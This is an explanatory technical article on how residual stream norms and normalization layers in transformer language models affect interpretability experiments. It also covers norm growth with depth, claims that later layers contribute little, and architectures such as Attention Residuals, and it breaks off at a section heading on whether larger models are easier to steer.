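# How residual stream norms and normalization layers affect interpretability experiments

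## The residual stream, normalization layers and interventions

A transformer language model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, often of several thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer, which works on each position separately. Each sublayer computes an output of the same size as the vector and adds it to the vector. The vector at any position is therefore a running sum of the token's embedding (its starting vector) and all the sublayer outputs added so far. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how a trained model arrives at its outputs, call this running sum the residual stream. Many of their experiments measure it, add something to it or remove something from it.

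The Euclidean length of a residual stream vector, called the residual norm, varies considerably between layers, models and token positions, and is often very large at the first token. Current models also contain normalization layers, which divide out this length at fixed points in the computation. Adding a vector of length 50 may therefore make a large change at one site and a negligible one at another. Some published findings about model internals depend on such a choice of scale and others do not, and distinguishing them takes a little algebra.

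### The pre-norm update

Write h for the residual vector at one position just before a sublayer, F for the sublayer and h′ for the vector just after it. In most current models

h′ = h + F(Norm(h)).

F receives a normalized copy of h, and its output is added to the original, unnormalized h. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, writes the MLP's F as a matrix that expands the normalized vector's dimension roughly fourfold, a nonlinear function applied to each entry, and a second matrix that restores the original dimension. In attention, F also takes in the vectors at earlier positions, each normalized by its own scale. After the last layer, the stream is normalized once more, and a final matrix (the unembedding) converts the result into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

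### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Two normalization layers cover nearly all the models that interpretability researchers study. For a vector x with d entries, mean μ and standard deviation σ,

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β, where σ² = mean((xᵢ − μ)²) + ε.

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, γ and β are learned vectors (the gain and the bias), and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The other layer drops the mean and the bias:

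RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/RMS(x), where RMS(x)² = mean(xᵢ²) + ε.

The divisor, σ or RMS(x), is the normalization scale, and the model computes it separately for each vector. Ignoring ε, RMS(x) is the length of x divided by √d. In *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed RMSNorm on the hypothesis that LayerNorm succeeds because of the division and that subtracting the mean contributes little. Across several tasks, RMSNorm gave results comparable to LayerNorm's and reduced running time by 7 to 64 percent. GPT-2, which is used in much interpretability work, has LayerNorm, while the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and recent OLMo models have RMSNorm.

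Before applying its gain, RMSNorm moves every vector to the nearest point on a sphere of radius √d, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean, which removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction, and then moves the result to the nearest point on the same sphere. The two operations are identical for vectors whose entries already average zero.

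*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains that most of LayerNorm is linear and that researchers can fold the linear parts into neighbouring weights without changing what the model computes. The gain γ scales the columns of the next matrix W, and the bias β adds a fixed vector Wβ to the bias that follows W. Subtracting the mean in advance from the embeddings and from every matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream gives the stream zero mean everywhere, which reduces LayerNorm to RMSNorm. Similarly, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) explains that RMSNorm followed by attention is equivalent to projection onto the unit sphere followed by attention with different parameters.

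The division in a normalization layer can't be folded into the weights, because no fixed matrix can divide by a number that depends on its own input. This complicates studying components one at a time. Each attention head and MLP contributes to the norm of the residual stream, so each has some influence on almost every later component through the normalization scale. Researchers often get around this by treating the scale as a constant. Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models to run with an actual constant in its place.

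LayerNorm's division by the norm also adds to what a network can compute. *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, a study by the AI safety company Conjecture, points out that the division preserves each vector's direction but bends lines and planes. Combined with stretches and shifts, this bending is enough to separate classes, and a network with LayerNorm as its activation function can learn to classify MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

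### Direction and relative strength

Multiplying x by a positive number c also multiplies its root-mean-square by c, so the two factors cancel. Zhang and Sennrich call this re-scaling invariance. The constant ε makes the invariance slightly inexact, but *ArchSpace* (2026) lists an ε of one millionth for both Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3, which matters only for vectors with extremely small entries. In a pre-norm model, the next sublayer therefore receives the direction of h but not its length.

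Now let an experimenter add a vector v to h. The sublayer receives Norm(h + v), which is the same as Norm(h/‖h‖ + v/‖h‖), where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The length of v therefore counts only in proportion to the length of h. The ratio ‖v‖/‖h‖ is the relative strength of the addition. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, writes out the full expression for a vector w of length one and a coefficient α:

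RMSNorm(h + αw) = √d γ ⊙ (h + αw)/√(‖h‖² + 2α⟨h, w⟩ + α²).

Only the ratio α/‖h‖ and the angle between h and w affect the result. As the coefficient α grows, the output approaches normalized w, so beyond some point increasing α further changes almost nothing at that sublayer.

Suppose v is perpendicular to h. The angle through which it turns the stream is then the arctangent of the relative strength.

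| Length of h | Length of v | Relative strength | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 26.6° |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 2.9° |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 26.6° |
| 100 | 500 | 5 | 78.7° |

Adding a vector of length 50 rotates the residual stream nine times as far at the site with the smaller norm as at the site with the larger norm, so two experiments that use the same coefficient at these sites are not equivalent.

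Perpendicular additions are a fair model of random ones, since random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to any given vector. Directions with a meaning can be further from perpendicular. In Kazei's data from the small model Qwen3-1.7B, a direction associated with refusing a question had an average cosine of 0.36 with the states that preceded refusals and 0.10 with those that preceded wrong answers. For such cases, *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (2026) splits the added vector into a part along h, equal to a times h, and a perpendicular part whose length is ρ times that of h. After normalization, the effect depends on ρ/(1 + a), the tangent of the angle by which the stream turns. A vector of length 50 at 60 degrees to an h of length 100 has 25 units along h and 43.3 across it, and turns the stream by 19.1 degrees. At 120 degrees to h, the same vector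 turns the stream by 30 degrees, because it also shortens the component along h. A vector exactly along h does not turn the stream unless it points backwards and is longer than h, in which case it reverses the stream's direction.

The raw length of a residual vector has no fixed meaning across models. If you multiply the embeddings of a pre-norm model with RMSNorm by ten, along with every matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream, every residual vector becomes ten times longer, but the normalized vectors and the predictions stay the same. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* gives the general form of this symmetry: the only changes of basis that preserve the outputs of a model with RMSNorm are rotations (including reflections) combined with a uniform scaling. These changes preserve angles and ratios of lengths, but not the meaning of a steering coefficient quoted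 on its own, such as 50.

### The derivative of RMSNorm

For small changes the effect of normalization has a compact form. Put u = h/‖h‖ for the unit vector along h, and leave out the gain, which only multiplies the result entry by entry. Moving h by a small δ changes the numerator of √d h/‖h‖ by δ and changes the length in the denominator by u·δ, the part of δ that lies along h. The quotient rule then gives the derivative

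(√d/‖h‖)(I − uuᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix and uuᵀ picks out the component along h. *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (2026) states this as a theorem, and *Chaos in reason* (2026) adds that LayerNorm has the same structure once h has lost its mean.

The factor 1/‖h‖ means that doubling the residual norm halves the effect of the same small change on the next sublayer. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, proved a bound with the same dependence for LayerNorm. Model builders have also found that short vectors can be too sensitive. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the open OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes how weight decay, a training rule that shrinks parameters, had made the token embeddings very small. Early in the network, the stream consists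 almost entirely of these embeddings, so the gradients there became large. The team exempted embeddings from weight decay, and sudden gradient spikes fell from 0.16 to 0.092 percent of training steps in a comparable run. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) describes a similar problem in OLMo 2, where the first token at certain layers gives a normalization layer an unusually small input, and caps the resulting amplification.

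The factor I − uuᵀ removes the part of a small change that lies along h, so a probe or gradient that works through a normalization layer cannot detect that part. *Neural Dimensional Analysis* shows that a change purely along h cancels exactly at any size, short of reversing h. The factor removes only one direction out of thousands, which generally matters little. In randomly initialized networks with the normalization on the stream itself, Everett found that the removal accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the full rank of the map from input to output, where rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which a change can get through. But if an experimenter's vector points along h, the factor removes all of it.

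The derivative is accurate only for small changes, and steering vectors are often not small. The linear formula's error is about 12 percent of the true normalized vector's length in the first row of the table above, and about 0.1 percent in the second. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), which uses the LayerNorm derivative to relate steering to changes in a model's weights, therefore recommends keeping interventions small.

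### Rescaling the stream

It might seem to follow that the length of h is irrelevant in a pre-norm model, since no sublayer receives it. That holds for one step only. Multiply h by c and the update becomes

h′ = ch + F(Norm(h)).

Rescaling h doesn't change F's output, but that output is now added to a vector of a different length. If h has length 100 and F adds a perpendicular vector of length 50, the stream turns by 26.6 degrees. If h is doubled, the same output turns it by 14.0 degrees, and if h is ten times longer, by 2.9 degrees. The next sublayer therefore receives an input with a different direction, and its output changes.

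Doubling the residual stream at some layer has the same effect on the model's predictions as leaving it alone and halving everything that later sublayers add at that position. Rescaling the stream leaves the predictions unchanged only after the last sublayer, because the final normalization is all that remains, and it removes the change in scale.

Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, regard this as a design flaw. Since the input normalization discards each token's residual norm, a sublayer cannot adjust the size of its output to the vector it will be added to, and can at best suit the average token. Multiplying each output by the current scale of the stream would make the direction of the result independent of ‖h‖, but they found this unstable in training, because sublayer outputs tend to point partly along their input and the growth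 compounds from layer to layer. Their working design removes the component along h from each output before scaling it.

### Where the normalization sits

The algebra so far applies to pre-norm models. The original Transformer of 2017 had a post-norm design, which normalizes the stream after each addition. Xiong and colleagues compared the two designs on a German-to-English translation task, with and without warmup, in which the learning rate starts very low and rises gradually. A post-norm model trained with the common optimizer Adam scored 8.45 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, without warmup and about 34 with it. A pre-norm model reached about 34 without warmup. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes pre-norm as the current standard. In pre-norm models, nothing resets the stream's length between layers, so it tends to grow with depth.

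OLMo 2 uses a different arrangement, which its developers call reordered norm. The sublayer takes the raw h, and its output is normalized before being added back to h. The developers also normalized the queries and keys, the vectors attention uses to compute how strongly one position draws on another. Neither change gave good results alone, but together they reduced spikes in the gradient. OLMo 3 keeps the arrangement, and *Olmo 3* (2025) says its modelling largely follows OLMo 2. Gemma 2 and GLM-4 normalize both the input and the output of a sublayer.

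| Design | Update | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | h′ = Norm(h + F(h)) | original Transformer, BERT |
| Pre-norm | h′ = h + F(Norm(h)) | GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, Mistral 7B |
| Reordered norm | h′ = h + Norm(F(h)) | OLMo 2, OLMo 3 |
| Both input and output | h′ = h + Norm(F(Norm(h))) | Gemma 2, GLM-4 |

The literature uses these names inconsistently. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) coined that term for the last row of the table but also applied it to OLMo 2, whose own equations have no normalization on the input. *LayerRoPE* (2026) and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) classify the OLMo models as post-norm, though *LayerRoPE* explains the difference in a footnote. The equation is therefore a better guide than the name to what an experiment did.

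In a reordered-norm model, the sublayer receives h without normalization, so its input retains the length of h. The normalization of queries and keys removes that length from the attention pattern, but the MLP is a nonlinear function of the raw vector, so rescaling h can change the direction of the MLP's output. The argument that rescaling h does not affect the next sublayer therefore fails for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. Relative strength still matters in these models, because the output normalization gives each addition a length that depends mainly on the gain, however long h is.

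Formulas written for one normalization design can also give wrong results on another. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) splits attention output into the contributions of individual heads in OLMo models. A check on their sum, which should give 1, gave 3.05 when the calculation omitted the output normalization and 0.9999 when it was included. In Llama 3.1, a pre-norm model, the calculation without output normalization gave 1.0008. The paper's main causal result was unaffected because it came from patching, which runs the model itself and so applies the model's normalization.

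### Four kinds of experiment

To ablate a component, the experimenter replaces its output with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input, and measures how the prediction changes. Ablation also changes the normalization scale at later layers, which rescales contributions that were not ablated. A measure called the direct effect includes this change at the final normalization, but direct logit attribution, a common shortcut, leaves it out.

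Activation patching needs two inputs, such as two sentences that differ in one name. The experimenter copies an activation from the run on one input into the matching place in the run on the other, and measures how much the output changes. Patching the whole residual vector copies its length as well as its direction, so later sublayers add their outputs to a vector of that length.

A probe is a simple classifier or regressor, usually linear, that a researcher trains on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether the model is about to refuse. Probing doesn't change the model. A probe can take either the raw h or its normalized form as input, but only the raw h retains the vector's length.

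Steering adds a vector, multiplied by a coefficient, to the residual stream while the model runs, to shift its behaviour. The vector is often the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that the individual differences have similar lengths across datasets, but that their averages differ widely in length because differences that disagree in direction cancel. A coefficient of 1 therefore adds a longer vector with some datasets than with others, even when the residual stream norm is the same.

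Kazei's steering experiments show why it is useful to express steering strength relative to the residual norm. In Qwen3-1.7B, the residual vectors just before the final normalization had an average norm of about 1,640. Kazei added a refusal direction there, only at the last token of the prompt, and tested the model on 30 questions it had previously answered wrongly. Without steering, 10 percent of the answers opened with a phrase typical of refusals. Coefficients of 500, 1,500 and 3,000, or about 0.3, 0.9 and 1.8 times the average norm, raised that share to 50, 97 and 100 percent.

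On Gemma 2 2B, Kazei's first coefficients were 6 to 25 times the residual scale, large enough to overwhelm the original state. A second run at 0.31 and 0.92 times the norm turned 30 and 40 percent of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3 to 20 percent for two random control vectors of the same norm as the tested vector. The gap is good evidence that the direction matters, though its size is uncertain because the samples were small. On Qwen, random vectors had no such effect below the residual norm, but above it one of them broke down some of the model's refusals, which shows that a vector's length alone can change behaviour at that strength.

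## Norm growth with depth and the claim that later layers do less

In 2023 Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner measured how the residual norm changes from layer to layer in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They ran the model on dozens of strings, most of them written by GPT-4 to resemble GPT-2's training data. Leaving out the first position, where the norm follows a different curve, they found that the norm grew by about 4.5 percent per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, which compounds to a factor of about 4.9 over those 36 layers.

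Heimersheim and Turner also measured the residual stream norm in other GPT-2 sizes and in models from the OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. In most of them, the norm grew exponentially over long stretches of layers, and in DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2 small it grew faster than exponentially. In some models from EleutherAI, which developed GPT-Neo and Pythia, the norm fell, which they had not expected.

Several later studies concluded that the second half of a language model contributes little. Norm growth is a common explanation, because a layer output of a given norm changes the residual stream proportionally less when the stream's norm is larger. Whether norm growth supports the conclusion depends on how fast the layer outputs grow too, and on which effects count as a layer's contribution.

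### How fast a sum of outputs grows

Adding layer outputs to the residual stream tends to lengthen it even if the outputs are unrelated. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, consider independent random outputs of length 1. Their squared lengths add up, so after L layers the stream has a length of about √L. The fifth layer's output is then half as long as the stream it joins, and the eightieth layer's output is 11 percent as long. If the outputs all point the same way, the length grows in proportion to L, which Figliolia and Millidge say can roughly happen early in training.

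Exponential growth requires outputs that get longer as the stream does. An output perpendicular to the stream and r times as long multiplies the norm by √(1 + r²). Growth of 4.5 percent needs an r of about 0.30, which turns the stream by 17 degrees. An output exactly along the stream produces the same growth with an r of only 0.045 and doesn't turn the stream at all. Heimersheim and Turner found that perpendicular outputs of the lengths they measured would have produced much less growth than they saw, so the real outputs must point partly along the stream. We can therefore infer little from the growth rate alone about how far each layer changes the stream's direction, which is what the next sublayer receives after normalization.

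### Larger weights or information that survives normalization

Normalization gives every sublayer an input of standard length, so a longer stream does not automatically produce longer outputs. Heimersheim and Turner considered two ways the outputs could still grow. Later layers might have larger weights, or some property of the stream might survive normalization and lengthen the outputs. One candidate is the number of features the stream contains, where a feature is a direction that stands for some property of the text. Two vectors of equal length can contain different numbers of features, and a sublayer might produce a longer output for the vector with more.

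For attention, they examined the matrices that determine what each of the 25 heads in a layer writes to the stream. The size of these matrices grew with depth at roughly the same rate as the attention outputs. For the MLPs, they gave every layer random vectors as inputs, normalized in the usual way. From layer 30 to layer 43, the outputs grew at the same rate as real MLP outputs, even though the random vectors contain nothing accumulated from earlier layers. Both results support the explanation that outputs grow with depth because later layers have larger weights.

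The match was incomplete. Random inputs produced much longer outputs than real ones, about five times as long for attention, and activated about four times as many MLP neurons. The MLP weight matrices did not grow at the expected rate, but the fraction of active neurons rose exponentially between about layers 5 and 20. This fraction rose on random inputs too, so the growth is built into the MLP weights even though it doesn't appear in their overall size.

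More recent work suggests that the gain γ in the normalization layers contributes to norm growth. Franke and colleagues trained an ordinary GPT model as a baseline for their own design, and they consider the gain the likely reason its later layers' outputs have larger norms. In Llama 2 7B, *LayerRoPE* found that about 99 percent of the gain's entries follow the same nearly steady upward path through the layers. Developers often exempt gains from weight decay, so training can enlarge them without a penalty. Growth in the gain may not explain the norm growth in GPT-2 XL, however. Heimersheim and Turner multiplied the gains into the neighbouring weights before measuring those weights, so a growing gain should have shown up in the MLP matrices.

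It is less clear why training would favour such growth. Heimersheim and Turner's preferred explanation is that overshadowing old information is easier than cancelling it. To cancel a vector v, a later sublayer must write −v at the right length, but it receives the stream only after division by the normalization scale, so it lacks the length of v. To overshadow v, it only has to write something longer. Because outputs grow by 4.5 percent per layer, new information outweighs old information without any layer having to delete anything. They offered this as a guess, and the weight tests neither support nor contradict it because they show how the growth arises, not why training would favour it. By the same reasoning, they suggested that the falling norms might occur because a model that can predict its own normalization scale could cancel old information accurately, which would shorten the stream.

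### Early outputs fade

Turner later gave an example of what growth does to an early output. Suppose the stream has length 100 at layer 0 and the MLP there adds an output of length 5. At 5 percent growth per layer, the stream has length 100 × 1.05³⁰, or about 432, thirty layers later. The early output has kept its length, but its share has fallen from 5 percent to 1.2 percent of the stream. If it is perpendicular to everything else, removing it would turn the stream by 2.9 degrees at layer 0 and by 0.7 degrees at layer 30. (A steering vector of fixed length likewise has less effect the later an experimenter adds it.)

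The example concerns early layers and doesn't imply that later layers do less. Growth in the stream reduces a later layer's relative strength only where that layer's outputs grow more slowly than the stream. An output of length 21.6 at layer 30 has the same relative strength as an output of length 5 at layer 0. In GPT-2 XL, attention and MLP outputs both grew at about the same rate as the stream, although attention outputs grew more slowly from around layer 30.

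Joseph Miller tested how much early outputs still matter by changing GPT-2 XL so that each sublayer received only the outputs of the previous k layers. As k rose from its smallest value, the model's loss (its average prediction error) fell from nearly 9 towards its normal value of 3.14, with the fastest drop between k = 10 and k = 25. That range is similar to the roughly 16 layers it takes an output to lose half its share of the stream at 4.5 percent growth per layer. The comparison is rough because a limit of 25 layers doesn't affect the first 25 layers, and because dropping old outputs reduces the stream's norm, which makes the remaining outputs relatively stronger after normalization.

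### Measures of what later layers contribute

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) make the best-known argument that later layers do less. They mainly tested Llama 3.1 70B, usually on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. They repeated the main measurements on other Llama and Qwen models.

They measured the relative strength of each layer's output by dividing its norm by the residual norm at that layer, and computed the cosine between the two vectors. They then skipped one layer at a time, leaving the stream as it was before that layer, and recorded the change in each later layer's output, as a fraction of that output's norm, and in the final probabilities. In a variant, they skipped the layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effects only at later ones. Finally, they used the logit lens, which applies the final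 normalization and the unembedding to an intermediate residual vector, to find the most probable next token at that point in the model.

| Measure | Result for the second half of the layers | Where the residual norm enters |
|---|---|---|
| Relative strength of outputs | Drops sharply near the middle, rises in the last few layers | As the divisor |
| Cosine between output and stream | Changes from mostly negative to positive | Nowhere, as cosines ignore length |
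| Effect of skipping on later layers | Weak | Through the normalization of later inputs |
| Effect of skipping on the current prediction | About as strong as for earlier layers | Through later inputs and the final normalization |
| Effect of skipping on later tokens | Almost none, except for a few layers near the top | Through the normalization of later inputs |
| Logit lens | Predictions start to approach the final one near the middle | Nowhere, as normalization removes length |

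A result can be real even if its measure depends on the residual norm. Relative strength is the right quantity for predicting how much one layer changes the next layer's input, apart from a correction for the angle between the layer's output and the stream. At a relative strength of 0.3, an output turns the stream by 17.5 degrees if its cosine with the stream is −0.3 and by 14.7 degrees if it is +0.3. Since the measured cosines were mostly negative before the middle of Llama 3.1 70B and positive after it, this correction would make the drop with depth somewhat larger.

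The weak effect of skipping a late layer on the layers after it is not independent evidence from the drop in late layers' strength relative to the residual stream, because the two results partly overlap. Skipping a layer removes its output vector from later inputs, and the resulting change in direction depends on that vector's length relative to the stream. The skipping experiment also shows that this small change in direction has small effects on later layers.

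The effect on the current prediction is different, because every layer's output also goes directly into the final sum. For example, an early output of length 5 in a stream of length 100 has a relative strength of 5 percent, while a late output of length 8 in a stream of length 400 has a relative strength of 2 percent, so the late output changes the next layer's input less. But the final normalization divides both outputs by the same number, so the late output's direct contribution is 1.6 times as long. In Llama 3.1 70B, outputs did grow with depth, though apparently more slowly than the stream. That would explain how late layers can have little influence on each other and still matter about as much to the prediction as early ones.

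A layer's output at one token can affect predictions at later tokens only through attention in the layers above. The last layer has none above it, so some decline in this effect with depth is unavoidable in any transformer. The sharp fall near the middle is more informative, particularly because the logit lens shows predictions starting to settle at about the same depth, and that result does not depend on the residual stream's norm.

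The claim therefore holds in a narrower form. In Llama 3.1 70B, the later layers add little that other layers or later tokens use, but they refine the current prediction, which depends on them. Csordás and colleagues draw much the same distinction but consider it wasteful to use half a model for refinement. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively* (2026) measures the same relative strengths and cosines in GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Phi and Llama models, and reports that later outputs shrink relative to the stream and point increasingly in its direction.

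Norm growth is less likely to affect two other results from Csordás and colleagues. First, they found no sign that models relied more on later layers for harder mathematics problems or for questions that need more steps. They compared easy and hard problems on the same layers of the same model, so norm growth largely cancels out, though they used only 20 examples per level. Second, they trained linear maps from the activations of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to those of the deeper 14B model. Each layer of the small model best predicted layers at the same relative depth in the large one, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers. A linear map can rescale its output freely, so norm growth cannot produce this match by itself.

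### Why neighbouring layers look alike

Another common argument for redundancy is that the residual stream hardly changes between late layers. Much of this similarity arises because each layer adds its output to the existing stream. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculate the similarity when every layer adds something entirely new, with outputs of equal size and no correlation between layers. The stream at layer 32 then contains 32 outputs and shares 30 of them with the stream at layer 30, so the standard similarity index they use is 30/32, or 0.94.

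They combine such similarities over all pairs of layers into one number, the effective depth. It equals the number of layers, L, if all the layers' streams are unrelated, and 1 if they are all alike. If every layer's output is entirely new, it equals 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2 and is 1.94 for a 32-layer model. A low score therefore can't show that a model leaves its layers unused.

Fifteen of the sixteen models that Gahtan and colleagues measured scored lower still, by 20 to 44 percent. Correlations between the outputs accounted for most of this gap. Uneven output sizes do not explain it, because the gap remained after matching the measured sizes.

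The exception, Gemma 3 12B, scored 17.6 percent above the reference value. The researchers had averaged the residual vectors over all tokens in each passage, which gives tokens with large norms more weight. When they scaled every token's vector to length 1 before averaging, Gemma scored below the reference value, as the other models still did.

### Layers that partly cancel each other

Some evidence goes against the idea that a model can overwrite but not easily cancel. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) computed cosines between the outputs of different layers over about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, the outputs of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, and in some cases −0.4. If two outputs are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first added.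 The outputs of layers further apart pointed in unrelated or similar directions.

Norm growth cannot produce this pattern, because cosines ignore length. Chance doesn't explain it either, since two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine below −0.1 only about once in ten billion cases. Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent cancellation in OLMo 7B after 5 percent of its training, but it had appeared by 21 percent and then strengthened. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion, so the correction responds to the previous layer's output.

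They found no such pattern in GPT-2, the family for which Heimersheim and Turner proposed their explanation. So the explanation may still be right for GPT-2, but it doesn't extend to models in general. Cancelling the previous layer's output may also be easier than cancelling older information. The stream's length changes little in one layer, so weights that suit the typical length can get the size of the correction approximately right.

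The corrections are strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, where outputs have a high relative strength. Some of that strength goes into additions that the next layer removes, so the lasting contributions of early and late layers may differ less than their relative strengths suggest. Patrawala and colleagues interpret the pattern as layers adding candidate features and later layers removing the unsuitable ones. On that reading, a removed output was still useful, because the next layer used it first.

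### Does limiting growth put later layers to work?

In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models that differed only in their number of layers. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it with the linear map that best imitated it raised the loss by more than 10 percent. A 24-layer model had 15 effective layers and a 32-layer model had 18. The deeper model therefore had a smaller share of effective layers, and the variance of its final residual stream was higher, but the comparison can't show that one caused the other. If norm growth does weaken later layers, limiting it should strengthen them.

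Their other experiments varied the growth more directly. Stronger weight decay, longer training sequences and sparse architectures were all associated with slower growth and more effective layers. The weight decay result seems to conflict with the usual explanation, which is that weight decay makes later layers less effective by keeping their outputs too small relative to the residual stream. Both effects could be real, since smaller weights in the earlier layers also reduce the norm of the stream that the later layers have to change.

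Slowing norm growth doesn't always help a model use its later layers better. LayerNorm Scaling divides each sublayer's normalized input by the square root of the layer number, so that later sublayers add less to the residual stream. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth* (2025) tested this method on three measures of later-layer use and found no improvement.

*LayerRoPE* found that a larger residual stream norm can go with better use of depth. Its method replaces the separate gains with one shared gain, which a few learned numbers adjust for each layer, on both the inputs and the outputs of sublayers. Training made the inputs smaller and the outputs larger, and the variance of the stream rose to between 4 and 100 times that of the ordinary model. Fitted scaling curves suggest that the method needs 3.4 times less compute to match the loss of a standard pre-norm model with 1.3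 billion parameters. In a separate test on narrow models, the loss kept falling almost steadily up to 512 layers, while ordinary pre-norm models stopped improving after 256. A large norm is a problem for later layers if their outputs stay small, but these results are good evidence that norm growth is not harmful in itself.

Figliolia and Millidge's norm-agnostic design controls that ratio directly. It removes the part of each output that lies along the stream, rescales the rest to a standard length, and multiplies the result by a learned maximum and by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. The stream's overall length therefore no longer affects how far a layer can turn it. Layers at different depths contributed roughly equally, and the benefit over ordinary transformers was largest in the deepest models. Residual norms in the ordinary models were up to 120 times those in the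 norm-agnostic ones.

### Attention Residuals

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, do away with the single running sum. *Depth Memory* (2026) writes the input to layer l in their full design as

aₗ = Σᵢ αₗ,ᵢ vᵢ,

where v₀ is the token's embedding, the other vᵢ are the outputs of earlier layers, and the weights αₗ,ᵢ are positive and add up to 1. Each layer has a learned query vector, and the model computes the weights from the products of this query with normalized copies of the vᵢ. A weighted average can't be longer than its longest member, so depth alone cannot make the input grow.

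Normalization stops an output from getting a large weight just because it is long, but the output enters the average at its original length, so the longer of two equally weighted outputs still has more influence. Block Attention Residuals, a version that uses fewer resources, adds outputs in the ordinary way within each block of layers and averages over the blocks, so some growth is still possible inside each block.

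Chen and colleagues trained a model with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The sizes of outputs and gradients were more even across depth, and results improved on every task they evaluated. Smaller replications had mixed results. In *Multi-Gate Residuals*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a validation loss of 2.592 with the full design and 2.621 with ordinary pre-norm in a 36-layer model. In *Delta Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) reported the opposite for a model with 7.6 billion parameters, whose perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 17.43 to 18.58. But their version averaged the accumulated streams at earlier layers, while the formula above averages separate outputs. Accumulated streams are nearly alike, for the reason Gahtan and colleagues give, so weighting them differently changes the average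 little. This negative result is therefore weak evidence about the original design, and when Luo and colleagues instead added a weighted average of separate outputs to the ordinary stream, perplexity fell to 16.00.

*DepthBench* (2026) found larger angles between the representations at different layers in models with Attention Residuals and in models with Hyper-Connections, which maintain several parallel streams. Angles don't depend on length, so they are better evidence of change than a difference in norms. Some of the increase is still expected from the design, because two weighted averages can have less in common than two successive running sums, which share most of their content.

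With this change, the relative strength of an intervention on one layer's output can differ from one later layer to the next. Doubling the output of layer 10 may strongly affect a layer that gives it a weight of 0.6 and barely affect one that gives it a weight of 0.01.

### Which models show the growth

Most current open models still have an ordinary residual stream, and *LayerRoPE* describes norm growth by orders of magnitude as nearly universal among them. The main exceptions are models whose designers have changed how layer outputs combine.

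| Models | Length of the stream with depth | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Grows about 4.5 percent per layer from layer 5 to 41 | Heimersheim and Turner |
| Some EleutherAI models | Falls | Heimersheim and Turner |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Grows rapidly, and faster than the sublayer outputs | Csordás and colleagues |
| nGPT, a research design that normalizes the stream after every update | Stays constant | Franke and colleagues |
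| AliceAI 80B | No running sum across blocks; growth possible within them | *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) |

The exceptions now include one of the largest open models, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and also uses Attention Residuals (Kimi, 2026). The AliceAI model uses the block version, with four attention and four MLP sublayers per block.

Normalizing a sublayer's output, as OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 do, does not prevent the residual stream's norm from growing. Figliolia and Millidge point out that a large gain can still increase the norm quickly. *LayerRoPE* found gains that increase with depth in 16 models, including both pre-norm models and models that normalize sublayer outputs.

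## Whether larger models are easier to steer

Published studies disagree about how steering changes with model size. A study of 512 concepts, published in *Science* in February 2026, reports that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable" (quoted in UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*). *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that steering had less effect on larger models. The same coefficient can be a strong intervention in one model and a weak one in another, so the choice of units for the coefficient could produce either trend.

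Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested this possibility on 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They first used common methods to show steerability rising with model size, then changed the methods to see whether it still rose.

### An apparent rise from 0.6B to 14B

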